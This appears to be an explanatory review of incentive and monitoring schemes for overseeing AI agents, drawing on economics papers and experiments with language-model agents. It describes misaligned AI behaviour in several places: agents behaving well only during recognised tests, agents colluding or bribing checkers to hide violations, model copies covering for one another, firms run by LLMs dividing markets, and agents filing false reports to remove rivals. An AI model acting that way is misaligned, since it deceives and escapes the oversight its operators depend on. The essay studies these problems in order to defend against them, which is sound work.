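With no limits on the agent, the expected squared error is the average bias squared plus the variance of the bias, so adding 0.01 to either does equal harm. This is no longer true when the agent's actions are limited. Suppose one training method leaves a bias of exactly 0.3, and another leaves a bias of 0.15 or 0.4 with equal probability, which is a lower average of 0.275. Without a cap, the predictable method is slightly better, with an error of 0.090 against 0.091. With the best cap, which is about 0.70 for both methods,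 the uncertain method is better, with an error of 0.050 against 0.054. The cap removes much of the harm when the bias is 0.4 and adds little error when it is 0.15.

The best cap depends only on the sum of the squared average bias and the variance, so the company can treat the two as interchangeable when it chooses how tight its limits should be. But reducing either one makes reducing the other more valuable, because an agent that is better aligned on average gets more freedom, and the company then has more to lose from misjudging it. A developer that expects to impose good limits should therefore choose a different training method from one that expects to impose none.

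Oddly, the model can give a lower error when a badly biased agent's bias is less certain. If the bias is known to be 0.4, the error under the best cap is 0.075. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, the average is still 0.4 but the error is 0.073. This compares two training methods, so it doesn't mean that a company should avoid examining the agent it has. If the company could find out whether the bias was 0.3 or 0.5 and set the cap accordingly, the error would fall to 0.069.

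### A weak monitor of a strong agent

A company that can't judge an agent's bias might ask a less capable AI system to do it. Bergemann and colleagues assume this monitor's one advantage is that it can see the stronger agent's bias, perhaps by reading the agent's chain of thought. The monitor can't tell what the right action is, and it has a bias of its own. They compare three powers the company could give the monitor.

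A monitor with the power to approve either lets the agent act freely or imposes the safe default of 0.5. A monitor with the power to set limits chooses which actions the agent may take. A monitor with the power to set rewards can cancel any part of the agent's bias. For example, it would remove a bias of 0.2 by lowering the reward by 0.4 for each unit of the action. Each power includes the one before it, so the monitor itself is never worse off with a broader power.

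The company can lose because the monitor steers the agent towards the monitor's own target. In one of the paper's examples, the monitor has a bias of 0.1 and the agent has a bias of either 0 or 0.3.

| Monitor's power | Error if the agent is unbiased | Error if the agent's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.090 |
| Set limits | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

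A monitor that can only approve does not interfere with an unbiased agent. It also approves the agent with a bias of 0.3, although the company would do slightly better with the default. A monitor that sets limits caps the biased agent at 0.9, when the company would have chosen 0.7, and needlessly stops the unbiased agent from going below 0.2. A monitor that sets rewards makes both agents overshoot by 0.1, which greatly improves the biased agent's result but introduces an error in the unbiased agent's.

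The best choice therefore depends on how likely the agent is to be biased. If the probability is below about 9 per cent, the company should let the monitor only approve or reject. If it is above about 12 per cent, the company should let the monitor set rewards. Between the two, limits are best. A less biased monitor should have more power. If its bias were 0.05, letting it set rewards would be best even when only 5 per cent of agents were biased.

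Bergemann and colleagues also construct a menu of reward schedules, from which the monitor chooses, that makes the agent take the right action even if the company knows only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. Each schedule cancels one level of bias in the agent. Each also leaves open two extreme actions, which tempt the agent only if the monitor has chosen the wrong schedule. If the monitor's bias is at most 0.1, the extreme actions could be 1.6 and −0.6. If the monitor understated the agent's bias by 0.1 to move the agent towards the monitor's own target, the agent would choose 1.6 a tenth of the time. The error by the monitor's own standard would rise from 0.010 to 0.030, so the monitor does better to choose honestly.

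The result assumes that the monitor never makes an honest mistake. If the monitor misjudged the agent's bias by 0.1, the company's expected error would be about 0.051, compared with at most 0.040 if the monitor set rewards freely. Few operators would also want to leave a disastrous action available, and make it attractive, to keep a monitor honest.

### Can the designer keep its word?

All these results assume that the designer sticks to the announced rules, as a company must when it commits to an audit rate. The designer can be strongly tempted to change them. In the case where abler agents are more biased, a company that sees a high score learns that the agent has a bias of 0.3, and would then prefer a cap of 0.7 to the promised 0.78. If it tightens the cap, later agents have a reason to fail the test. Rauba and colleagues concede that a contract with an AI model is ill-defined, and it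 is hard to see who would hold the company to such a promise.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) show how much commitment can matter in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*. In their model, the principal can't limit the agent's actions or punish it, and can only test it before deciding whether to deploy it. But the principal can erase the agent's memory between tests and make the tests look like real work. Suppose a company gains 4 points if a deployed agent behaves well and loses 1 if it behaves badly. Half of all agents are misaligned, and a misaligned agent gains 2 points by behaving badly and loses 1 by behaving well. If the company deploys an agent without testing, it gains 1.5 points on average.

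Tests add nothing if the agent can recognise them, because a misaligned agent will behave well until the company deploys it. If a misaligned agent can't tell a test from real work, it has to behave well equally often in both. It expects to lose from deployment if it behaves well more than two-thirds of the time. An agent at that limit would pass ten tests in a row only 1.7 per cent of the time, so a company that deploys only agents with perfect records screens out almost all misaligned ones and can expect close to 2 points.

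A company does better still if it can commit to rejecting agents whose records fall short, even when deploying them would be profitable. With enough tests, it can get misaligned agents to behave well almost two-thirds of the time and then deploy them too, which brings its expected gain close to 3.17 points. If agents know that the company will deploy them anyway, they have no reason to behave well. Without commitment, the company can't expect more than 2 points.

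Screening therefore needs only that the agent can't tell when it is being tested. This is hard to ensure, since Bergemann and colleagues cite work in which leading models distinguished tests from real use well above chance. Chen and colleagues find that a principal who can commit and can run enough tests can still screen effectively when the agent gets imperfect clues about whether it is being tested.

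### Can the designer set any reward?

The conclusion that tests are useless when abler agents are more biased holds only if the company uses nothing but permissions. An abler agent with a bias of 0.3 loses about 0.05 points, by its own standard, when its cap is 0.7 instead of 0.9. A bonus for a high score that slightly exceeds this loss would make it worthwhile for the agent to reveal its ability. This follows from the condition for honesty, because a weaker agent can't imitate an abler one to collect the bonus.

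A company gives up nothing by adding such a bonus in training, but it is much less clear what it could offer an agent that is already at work. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* discusses making an AI system's best cooperative option more attractive by the system's own values, which it calls "rewarding cooperation". To do this, a company would need to know what the agent values and be willing to provide it, but here the company lacks that knowledge.

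Rewards also depend on what the designer can measure. A designer that can observe both the action and the state of the task exactly can enforce any action the agent is able to take, but rewards achieve nothing if it can observe neither. The discussion around *Alignment as equilibrium design*, which treats alignment as a matter of incentives and correction, raises the objection that people also want AI systems to behave well when nobody can check. That depends on how training generalises to new situations. Permissions have an advantage when behaviour is hard to check, because a company can block an action without knowing whether it would have been right.

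### Will agents settle on the intended result?

Bergemann and colleagues require honesty and obedience to be an equilibrium, but not the only one. This matters little for a single agent, but a group may settle on a different equilibrium. For example, the company with capacity for 50 cases a day could end up with nearly full compliance or almost none under the same rules. Among the paper's schemes for groups, linking two agents' rewards leaves only one equilibrium, while scoring agents against their peers' reports may leave others, including collusive ones.

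The agents must also be good enough at finding their best choice. Rauba and colleagues respond to doubts about this by arguing that developers explicitly train AI agents to optimise, so the assumption of rational choice fits them better than it fits people. That may be true of the goals in training, but the rules in this model rely on rational choice to different degrees. A cap, like any limit on permissions, works even on an agent that doesn't respond to incentives, whereas a scheme that pays agents to reveal their abilities works only if they understand the payment and respond to it.

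### Rules that correct themselves

The model also covers only one round of reporting and acting. A long series of actions can count as one action, but the designer can't revise the rules along the way. The economist Lynne Kiesling discusses this limitation on her site, Knowledge Problem. She calls the model an excellent foundation but argues that it needs ideas from control theory, the engineering study of systems that compare their state with a target and act to close the gap. Testing an agent once and then deploying it doesn't provide this feedback. Maximising a reward doesn't either, because nothing corrects the agent when the measured reward and the intended result start to diverge.

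Her example is transactive energy, which coordinates household devices such as water heaters and car chargers through a market. Every few minutes the devices submit bids for electricity, and the bids set the price. If too many devices need power at once, the price rises and some of them wait. A year-long trial on the Olympic Peninsula in the United States involved more than a hundred households on a power line whose capacity varied between 500 and 1,500 kilowatts. Households that paid the changing price saved 27 per cent on their bills and reduced peak demand by 15 to 17 per cent.

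The same idea could apply to AI agents that share a testing cluster. Suppose the cluster can handle 1,000 runs an hour, and each of 100 agents requests 20 runs an hour, minus 2 for every point charged per run. A price of 5 points fills the cluster. If a software update raises that 20 to 30, the agents will request 2,000 runs an hour at a fixed price of 5 points. A price that rises until requests match capacity will settle at 10 points, without anyone needing to know what changed in the agents.

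This works because the operator can measure cluster use and a brief overload does little harm. Many violations don't meet both conditions. One reader replied to Kiesling that if two permitted tools can be combined to leak a database, a market that sets prices every five minutes will respond too late. Feedback is better for controlling how much of a shared resource agents use than for preventing a single irreversible act, for which the company would still need a fixed prohibition.

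Kiesling also asks who may change the rules when conditions change. Drawing on Ostrom's work on shared resources, she points out that an electricity market has an operator with the authority to revise its rules. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, by contrast, the designer starts with fixed beliefs and never has to reconsider the rules. In her view, this difference is arguably what separates a mechanism from an institution.

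However, agents can have less reason to report honestly if a company is free to revise its rules. If the company tightens its limits whenever an agent reveals a new ability, agents have a reason to reveal less. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Factories, for example, held back output because a good year would raise the next year's target. Transactive energy reduces the problem by fixing the bidding procedure in advance and letting only the price change. A company could similarly announce in advance how test results and incidents will affect an agent's permissions. It could then keep those terms for agents it has already tested, unless one poses a serious danger, and apply any revision only to later agents.

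## Using agents to check one another

A company that can't judge an agent's work directly can use other agents to check it. It could score one agent's report against another's, base an agent's reward on how far its action differs from another agent's, or reward agents for finding violations. These methods reduce the company's own checking, but all become much less effective if the agents collude.

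### Scoring a report by what it predicts

Suppose two agents each test a program before its release. Half of all programs are sound and pass both tests. The other half are flawed and fail exactly one test, which is equally likely to be either agent's. The company wants to release only sound programs, but it sees only the agents' reports, and each agent gains 1 point by approving a release. An agent that finds a failure therefore has a reason to report a pass.

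Bergemann and colleagues use an example with these numbers to show how peer scoring can help. Peer scoring rewards an agent according to how well its report predicts the other agent's report. An agent whose test failed knows that the program is flawed and that the other test passed. An agent whose test passed gives the other test only a 2/3 probability of having passed, because in four typical programs its own test passes on three and both tests pass on two.

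The company treats each agent's report as a forecast of the other agent's report. To score the forecast, it doubles the probability the forecast gave to what the other agent actually reported, then subtracts the sum of the squares of the forecast's probabilities. A report of a pass counts as a forecast that gives a pass probability 2/3 and a fail probability 1/3. If the other agent also reports a pass, the score is 2 × 2/3 − (4/9 + 1/9), or 7/9.

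| | Other agent reports a pass | Other agent reports a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports a pass | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports a fail | 1 | −1 |

An agent whose test passed expects to score 5/9 if it says so and 1/3 if it reports a fail. An agent whose test failed scores 1 if it says so and 7/9 if it reports a pass. Lying lowers an agent's expected score by 2/9 in both cases. The company also deducts a point from any agent that approves a release, which cancels the agent's gain from approving. It forbids agents to go against its decision. Each agent then does best by reporting honestly if the other does too.

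This method can enforce any policy the agents are able to carry out, provided that rewards can be as large as needed and different types of agent expect different reports from their peers. The smaller the difference in expectations, the larger the rewards must be. If one type expects a pass 50 per cent of the time and another expects it 51 per cent of the time, an agent that pretends to be the other type lowers its expected score by 0.0002 points. To offset a 1-point gain from lying, the company would have to multiply the scores by 5,000. The method can't separate types with identical expectations, and an agent that would leak customer records may expect the same reports from its peers as one that wouldn't.

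The company must also know what each type believes about its peers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) avoids this requirement by using a small language model, called the expert, to make the forecasts. The expert estimates how likely agent B was to give its answer, reads agent A's answer, and estimates again. Agent A's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the second estimate to the first. If A's answer raises the estimate from 10 to 40 per cent, A scores about 1.4. If it lowers the estimate to 5 per cent, A scores about −0.7. The expert doesn't need access to the right answer. A well-informed agent can often predict where a less informed one will go wrong, so its answer tends to make other answers easier to predict.

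To test this, Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one, without using the correct answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many. Training on a 7-billion-parameter model's direct judgments of the answers worked less well.

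Direct judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer scores still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert able to solve the problem alone gains little from another agent's answer. A weaker expert relies on that answer, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and receives a much lower score.

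The scores are noisy, however. When two copies of a model answered the same question, one honestly and one deceptively, the honest copy scored higher on between 44 and 81 per cent of questions, depending on the models. Peer scores are therefore better for comparing agents over many tasks than for deciding whether a particular report is true. How well they track accuracy also varies by subject. The correlation between average score and accuracy was about 0.8 in biology and mathematics, almost zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An operator should test the method on tasks with known answers before relying on it elsewhere.

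### Rewards that depend on the gap between two agents

Peer scoring is meant to get honest reports from agents, while coupled rewards are meant to correct their actions by making each agent's reward depend on the difference between its action and another agent's.

Suppose two agents, like the one in the earlier budget example, know the right share to spend on a repair when the company doesn't. Agent 1 aims 0.2 too low and agent 2 aims 0.2 too high, and each dislikes missing its own target by an amount equal to the square of the miss. The company now deducts from each agent's reward 4.5 times the square of the gap between their choices. Each agent moves its choice towards the other's until moving further would increase its dislike of missing its target by as much as it reduced the deduction. They end up 0.02 below and 0.02 above the right share. Because their biases are equal and opposite,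 the midpoint of their choices is still the right share. A deduction of 49.5 times the squared gap would reduce each error to 0.002.

A simple penalty for disagreement works less well when the agents' biases are unequal. If agent 1 aims 0.1 too low and agent 2 aims 0.3 too high, the deduction of 4.5 draws them together around a point 0.1 too high.

Bergemann and colleagues show how to correct this if the company knows how the biases are related. Suppose it knows that agent 2's bias is three times as large as agent 1's and in the opposite direction, but doesn't know the size of either. It can deduct twice the squared gap from agent 1 and seven times the squared gap from agent 2. The larger deduction gives the more biased agent a stronger incentive to move, and the two again stop 0.02 below and 0.02 above the right share. Under these deductions the gap is always a tenth of the difference between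 the biases, so the company can calculate the biases from the agents' choices without asking the agents to report them. A gap of 0.04 means that the biases differ by 0.4, and the three-to-one ratio identifies them as −0.1 and 0.3.

The company has to know this relation in advance, which is demanding. If the biases can vary independently, a difference of 0.4 might come from biases of −0.1 and 0.3 or of −0.2 and 0.2, and the company can't tell which correction to make. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how best to design coupled rewards in that case. The method also needs agents that lean in opposite directions. Two copies of one model are likely to lean the same way, and then there is no gap between them to penalize, so they keep their full bias.

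### Paying agents to find violations

Agents can also inspect one another. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) considers a website where agents post content subject to rules such as a ban on copyrighted images. Because the system is open, an agent can leave and return under a new name, and fines may be impossible to collect. The mechanisms instead use tokens with no value outside the site.

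An agent pays one token to submit a post. Another agent, chosen at random from those that volunteer, checks the post before it appears. The checker earns tokens only if it finds a violation. If one post in five breaks the rules, the reward is five tokens, so that a check earns one token on average. Agents check posts because they need tokens to submit their own. New agents start with no tokens, so an agent gains nothing by leaving and rejoining.

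If agents have too many tokens, nobody volunteers to check, and if they have too few, many can't post. Alechina and colleagues therefore keep the total constant by only transferring tokens between agents. The token for each post goes to a randomly chosen agent, and each reward comes from a randomly chosen agent with enough tokens.

If all violations are accidents, this system has an equilibrium in which a volunteer checks each post and the site discards every bad one before anyone sees it. The same rules have another equilibrium in which nobody checks anything, so the operator would need to announce the intended equilibrium and get enough agents to follow it.

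Checkers can't remove deliberate violations entirely because, as in the inspection game, they would stop checking if there were nothing to find. But here the operator can choose how many remain. Suppose an honest post is worth 1 point to the agent that submits it, a bad post is worth 2 if it appears, and a post that a checker rejects is worth nothing. If the site has half of all posts checked, agents gain equally from honest and bad posts. The operator sets a target, say 1 per cent bad posts, and pays checkers 100 tokens for each one they find. If the rate rises to 2 per cent, the site has 75 per cent of posts checked, which makes bad posts unprofitable. If the rate falls below the target, the site cuts back its checks and bad posts become worthwhile again.

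The operator can set the target violation rate as low as it likes, but not at zero, because checkers earn tokens by finding violations. At a target of 0.1 per cent, about one check in every 1,000 finds a violation and earns a reward of 1,000 tokens. In simulations with 1,000 agents, Alechina and colleagues found that the distribution of tokens settled quickly and stayed stable. However, the simulated agents followed the intended strategies by assumption, so the result doesn't show that real agents would.

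The system also assumes that a checker never misses a violation and can prove it instantly to everyone else. That might be true for a copyrighted image but probably not for a misleading summary. The proof stops checkers from earning tokens with false accusations. In separate work, Alechina and colleagues have combined tokens with peer prediction for rules on which agents may reasonably disagree.

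### When the agent can pay its checker

All three designs rely on equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone, but two agents may still gain by changing together. In the program-testing example, honest agents score 2/3 of a point on average. If they agree to always report a pass, each scores 7/9, and the company releases every flawed program. The coupled scheme for unequal biases also fails if the agents maximise their combined reward, because both would then end up about 0.1 too high.

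The economist Jean Tirole published a standard model of this problem in 1986. A principal employs a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence, which it can hide but not invent, and the agent can bribe it to stay silent. Tirole concluded that the principal should make bribery unprofitable by paying the supervisor at least as much for evidence as the agent would pay to suppress it.

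The earlier coding agent gains 1 point by skipping a security check, and a 30 per cent chance of losing 5 deters it. If another agent does the checking and earns 2 points for each violation it reports, the coding agent can offer it 3 points to stay silent when it finds one. The checker then gets 3 points instead of 2, and the coding agent loses 3 instead of 5. The coding agent's expected loss from skipping the security check falls to 0.9 points, less than the 1 point it gains, so it skips the check.

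A reward above 5 points would rule out this bargain, but a heavier sanction requires a larger reward. If the company doubles the sanction, the coding agent will give up to 10 points for silence, so the checker's reward has to double as well. The company can offer a smaller reward if it makes bribes harder to deliver. If half of every bribe were lost, the coding agent would have to give up 5 points for the checker to receive 2.5, so any reward above 2.5 would be enough. AI agents might offer computing time, access to files or a favourable review in return for silence, so restricting private exchanges of these would help. In Alechina and colleagues' system, all agents keep track of everyone's tokens, and the rules provide no way to lend them.

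No reward for the checker is enough to prevent collusion if the two agents make their arrangement before the violation. If the checker reports the violation for a reward of 5 points, the reward covers the coding agent's sanction, and together they keep the 1 point gained by skipping the check. A reward of 6 points would earn them even more, and they might stage violations in order to report them. The company should therefore choose the checker at random after the work is finished. Alechina and colleagues do this, and they also choose at random who pays the reward, so a group that plants violations is as likely to pay for them as to profit from them.

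Choosing checkers at random works against small groups of colluding agents, but makes no difference if every agent is colluding. If 50 of 1,000 agents are colluding, a bad post by one of them has a 4.9 per cent chance of being checked by another. If that is too high, for example because the target is 1 per cent, the site can have two agents check each post and require both to approve it. The chance that both belong to the group is about 0.24 per cent.

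### When the checkers are copies

A checker may not need a bribe to overlook a violation by another copy of the same model. If the two have the same aims, the checker may prefer to let the violation pass even when reporting it would earn a reward. Unrelated agents that agree to collude also each have an incentive to break the agreement. In the program-testing example, an agent whose partner always reports a pass can raise its own score from 7/9 to 1 by reporting a fail. Copies that care only about their combined score would not do this, because the partner's score would fall from 7/9 to 1/9, which is more than the agent would gain.

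Copies can also fail together without sharing any aim. Suppose one checker misses 20 per cent of violations. If three checkers make independent mistakes, only 0.8 per cent of violations get past all three. But if half of each checker's misses are violations that no copy of the model can recognise, about 10.1 per cent get past three copies, and adding more copies cannot reduce this below 10 per cent. Peer scoring makes the problem harder to notice, because agents with the same blind spot predict each other's wrong answers well and earn high scores for them.

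Qiu and colleagues showed how this can happen by giving the same questions to four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model and telling some of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored better when there were two deceivers, but results were mixed with three. The researchers have no guarantee against collusion, which they describe as an open problem.

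Using different models is the obvious remedy. Qiu and colleagues also tested groups drawn from three model families and found that peer scoring still worked best with weak experts, so the method doesn't depend on honest answers coming from similar models. Their theory also favours variety, because when agents start with different expectations, answering honestly is close to the best strategy only if the pool of agents and experts is large and representative.

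Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel suggested, while discussing the Hugging Face attack, that a model with an independent origin might be more likely to report a conspiracy. Cotra doubted that openly available models could keep the most advanced ones in check, because they would be much less capable. Qiu and colleagues' tiny expert model partly answers her doubt, since it helped train a much larger model. But it worked by comparing the larger models' answers, so it would be little use if they all deceived it in the same way. A company could instead use models of similar ability from several developers, but it should measure how often they miss the same violations before treating their checks as independent.

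### Rewards for confessing

Competition authorities face a similar problem with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. Many offer leniency to the first member to confess, reducing or waiving its penalty. This gives each member a reason to distrust the others.

Suppose two agents gain 3 points each by colluding. The company has a 10 per cent chance of catching them and would fine each 20 points. The expected penalty is 2 points, so each agent gains 1 point on average by colluding. The company then promises immunity to the first agent that confesses and provides proof. If its partner stays silent, an agent avoids the expected penalty of 2 points by confessing. If its partner confesses, the agent loses 20 points by staying silent but 10 on average by also trying to confess, because it has an even chance of being first. Confessing is better in both cases. An agent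 that foresees this expects to lose 7 points overall by colluding, so it has no reason to start.

Immunity may not be enough when collusion would continue for a long time. If each agent expects a further 10 points from it, silence is worth 8 points after allowing for the risk of discovery. The company would then have to add a reward of more than 8 points for confessing, but it should keep the reward below 14. With a larger reward, two agents could collude once, gain 6 points between them, have one confess and still have a net gain after the other's 20-point sanction. A reward for an outside agent that reports the collusion needs similar limits, and the company should give either reward only for evidence it can check.

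Leniency depends on each agent caring about its own penalty. Two copies that care only about their combined penalty would both stay silent, because their expected total loss is 4 points if neither confesses and a certain 20 if one does. Even selfish copies might stay silent if each expects the other to reason exactly as it does, since each would then expect to lose 2 points if both stay silent and 10 if both confess. The same reasoning lets programs cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they can read one another's code. Leniency is therefore more promising for groups of different models than for copies of the same model.

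The developer must also keep its promise of immunity, which is harder if it trains on the records. If an agent confesses to a violation and the developer gives the whole attempt a low score because of that violation, training discourages the confession as well as the violation, and later copies may learn to stay silent. To avoid this, the developer could leave such attempts out of training, or score the confession separately from the conduct it reveals.

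## Experiments with rules and penalties in groups of language-model agents

Fines, audits and offers of immunity work only if agents respond to them. Since 2025, several researchers have tested this by placing language models in simulated markets, fisheries and contribution games, then adding rules or penalties. Enforcement worked well in some experiments, but in others agents used it against one another or contributed less once they could punish.

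### A market with and without a regulator

In January 2026, Pierucci and colleagues reported an experiment with a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold two products and could make at most 100 units a round. The researchers copied the market from an earlier study, in which each product's price was $100 minus 50 cents for each unit sold. One firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs.

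With these numbers, competing firms would each make about 47 units of the product they make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Prices would be about $63, and each firm would earn about $1,444 a round. If the firms instead colluded by dividing the market, each would make 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. Prices would rise to $70, and each firm would earn $1,800. Either firm could earn an extra $200 in one round by selling 20 units of the other firm's product, so the arrangement lasts only if each expects the other to retaliate.

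The firms could not send each other messages. Each model saw the market's recent history, kept notes between rounds and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and tested all six pairings, including each model with itself. They ran each pairing 15 times under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition.

The first condition had no rules. In the second, each firm's prompt included a notice that prohibited firms from colluding, dividing markets or restricting output. The notice warned that production decisions might be monitored, but nothing happened to a firm that ignored it. In the third, software enforced rules during play.

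### One violation in the governance graph

The enforcement software followed a governance graph, a public table that lists the states a firm can be in, the violations that move it between states, and the sanctions attached to each. The software could make only the moves listed in the graph, and it recorded each one in a log that nobody could edit.

| State | What happens to the firm | How the firm can leave |
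|---|---|---|
| Active | Nothing | A violation brings a warning |
| Warning | A public notice, with no cost | The warning expires, or further violations bring a fine |
| Fined | It loses 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and at least $200 | It behaves well for long enough, or spends a credit |
| Suspended | It can produce nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |
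| Credited | It briefly has the status "rehabilitated" | It becomes active again, or a violation brings a new warning |

Suppose the two firms divide the market completely. A detection program checks the public market data against fixed thresholds, without using a language model. It looks for firms that change output in step, firms whose outputs stay nearly identical, products dominated by one firm, and firms that concentrate on one product. It finds the last two patterns and opens a case against firm 1, citing a rule that firms must choose their quantities independently. A second program confirms that the graph allows a move from active to warning, makes the move and logs it. In the next round, both firms read that firm 1 is under review. Firm 1 also reads a warning that penalties will follow if the pattern continues, and advice to diversify across products.

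If firm 1 ignores the warning, the lowest fine is 35 per cent of its $1,800 profit, or $630, which is more than the $356 it gains from a round of market division. By the usual deterrence condition, a fine at this rate is enough to deter the firm if it follows more than 56 per cent of the rounds in which the firm divides the market. At the 100 per cent rate, 20 per cent of those rounds is enough.

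If firm 1 starts making both products, two clean rounds earn it a credit, which it can use to lower its fine by one level. It gets no relief while either firm has more than about 77 per cent of a product's sales. Recovery could be slow. One firm run by GPT-5 Mini was last fined in round 11, for $1,442, but was still on the 100 per cent rate in round 25.

### What enforcement changed

Pierucci and colleagues gave each run a collusion tier from 0 to 4, based on how far the firms' specialisation and each product's concentration exceeded the levels expected under competition. Complete market division scores 4.

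| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Compared with no rules, enforcement lowered the mean tier by 1.28 standard deviations, specialisation by 1.51 and concentration by 1.05. Compared with the written prohibition, it lowered the mean tier by 1.21. An effect of 0.8 is usually considered large. Runs of the same pairing are not fully independent, so the researchers also treated each pairing as a single observation. All six pairings improved, which would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time. The written prohibition had little effect overall, and two firms that both ran GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it.

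Over the 90 runs, the software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had none of these. The threat of a fine alone therefore did not deter most firms, which broke the rules first and changed course later, if at all.

A more serious weakness is that firms received notices to diversify, and the collusion tier measures whether they did. Suppose each firm in the example makes 30 units of each product. Prices stay at $70, as under complete division, and each firm earns $1,500, which is still more than it would earn by competing, yet the collusion tier falls to 0. The detection program might flag the identical outputs, but that would not change the tier. Profits fell by only about 16 per cent under enforcement, and the fines may account for part of that. Some firms may have stopped specialising without competing much harder, so prices would be a better test of whether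 customers gained.

### When agents abuse the reporting system

The software in the Cournot market could read everything it needed from public data. An operator without such data may have to rely on agents to report one another, and agents can lie. The models of bribery discussed earlier assume that a checker can hide evidence but not invent it. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), a study listed at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), dropped that assumption.

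They built three simulated environments, each with written rules adapted from real policies:

- In the marketing environment, 16 to 64 agents wrote posts to promote products, and 64 simulated users voted for the posts they preferred. The rules banned deceptive claims, among other things.
- In the chatbot environment, 16 to 64 agents competed in pairs to answer the same request, and five simulated users chose between them. The rules banned harmful content and breaches of privacy.
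- In the fishing environment, 4 to 20 agents shared a lake that began with 3,000 fish and could collapse if they caught too many. The rules required sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

Half the agents in each population were good and half were bad, and most of the experiments used Qwen3-Next-80B. The researchers produced bad agents in four ways. They trained some on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments, and trained matching good agents on sound advice and secure code. They produced the other bad agents with three different prompts, which told them to win at all costs, hinted at abusing the reporting system, or explicitly told them to abuse it. This gave 12 combinations of environment and population. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated it with eight random seeds.

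Under the simplest rule, a single report removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code filed many false reports against competitors without being trained or told to. In the marketing and chatbot environments, good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing environment, the agents with this training reported mostly real violations. The false reports look strategic, because a marketing agent benefits from removing any competitor, while a fishing agent gains most by removing those that take too many fish. Agents prompted to win at all costs were less selective, and their false reports in the fishing environment removed most of the population within three rounds.

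Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other rules. The first has a small language model check every report before removing anyone. The second, called Backfire, also removes an agent whose report the checker rejects. The other two keep a running estimate of each agent's reliability as a reporter. An agent with v confirmed reports and f rejected ones has a reliability of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f),

so every agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to a suspicion score for the accused, and the checker examines the case once that score reaches 2/3. A trusted agent can therefore trigger a check alone, while an unreliable one needs support from others or several attempts.

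An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true and false reports. With four of each, its reliability is still 0.55, and two more reports are enough to trigger a check. The last rule therefore makes each false report count for more than the one before, by replacing f with k(1 + 2 + … + f), where k is a fixed multiplier. If k is 3, the same agent's reliability falls to 0.16 and it needs five reports to trigger a check.

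The researchers scored each rule by how well it removed violators while sparing compliant agents. A rule that scores 1 does no better than removing agents at random. The first three columns of scores are for the bad agents produced by training.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbot | Fishing | Lowest score in all 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
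| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reliability estimate | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reliability with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

The escalating rule came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in eight it used less of the checker's time than checking every report. Backfire did better against agents with open instructions to abuse the system, scoring as high as 6.83 in the chatbot environment. Such agents soon filed enough false reports to be removed, but Backfire also removed good agents for honest mistakes. An operator that doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect would do better with the escalating rule.

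The escalating penalty reduces only an agent's influence as a reporter. An agent is never removed for a false report, so a bad agent that otherwise follows the rules can stay. The scores measure which agents each rule removed, not whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better, so they are evidence about containment more than deterrence. They also depend on language models as judges. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini to decide which agents had really broken the rules, and a more expensive judge agreed with it on 81 to 89 per cent of agents.

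### Games in which punishment failed

The clearest failures occur in the public goods game, which economists use to study free-riding. In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing one costs the contributor 0.6 tokens but returns 1.6 to the group. Each player finishes the round with 32 tokens if all four contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. In the version with punishment, players see one another's contributions and can then pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another player.

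People usually contribute less and less in the basic game, and much more when they can punish. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared human results with those of six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Punishment raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the models' contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens.

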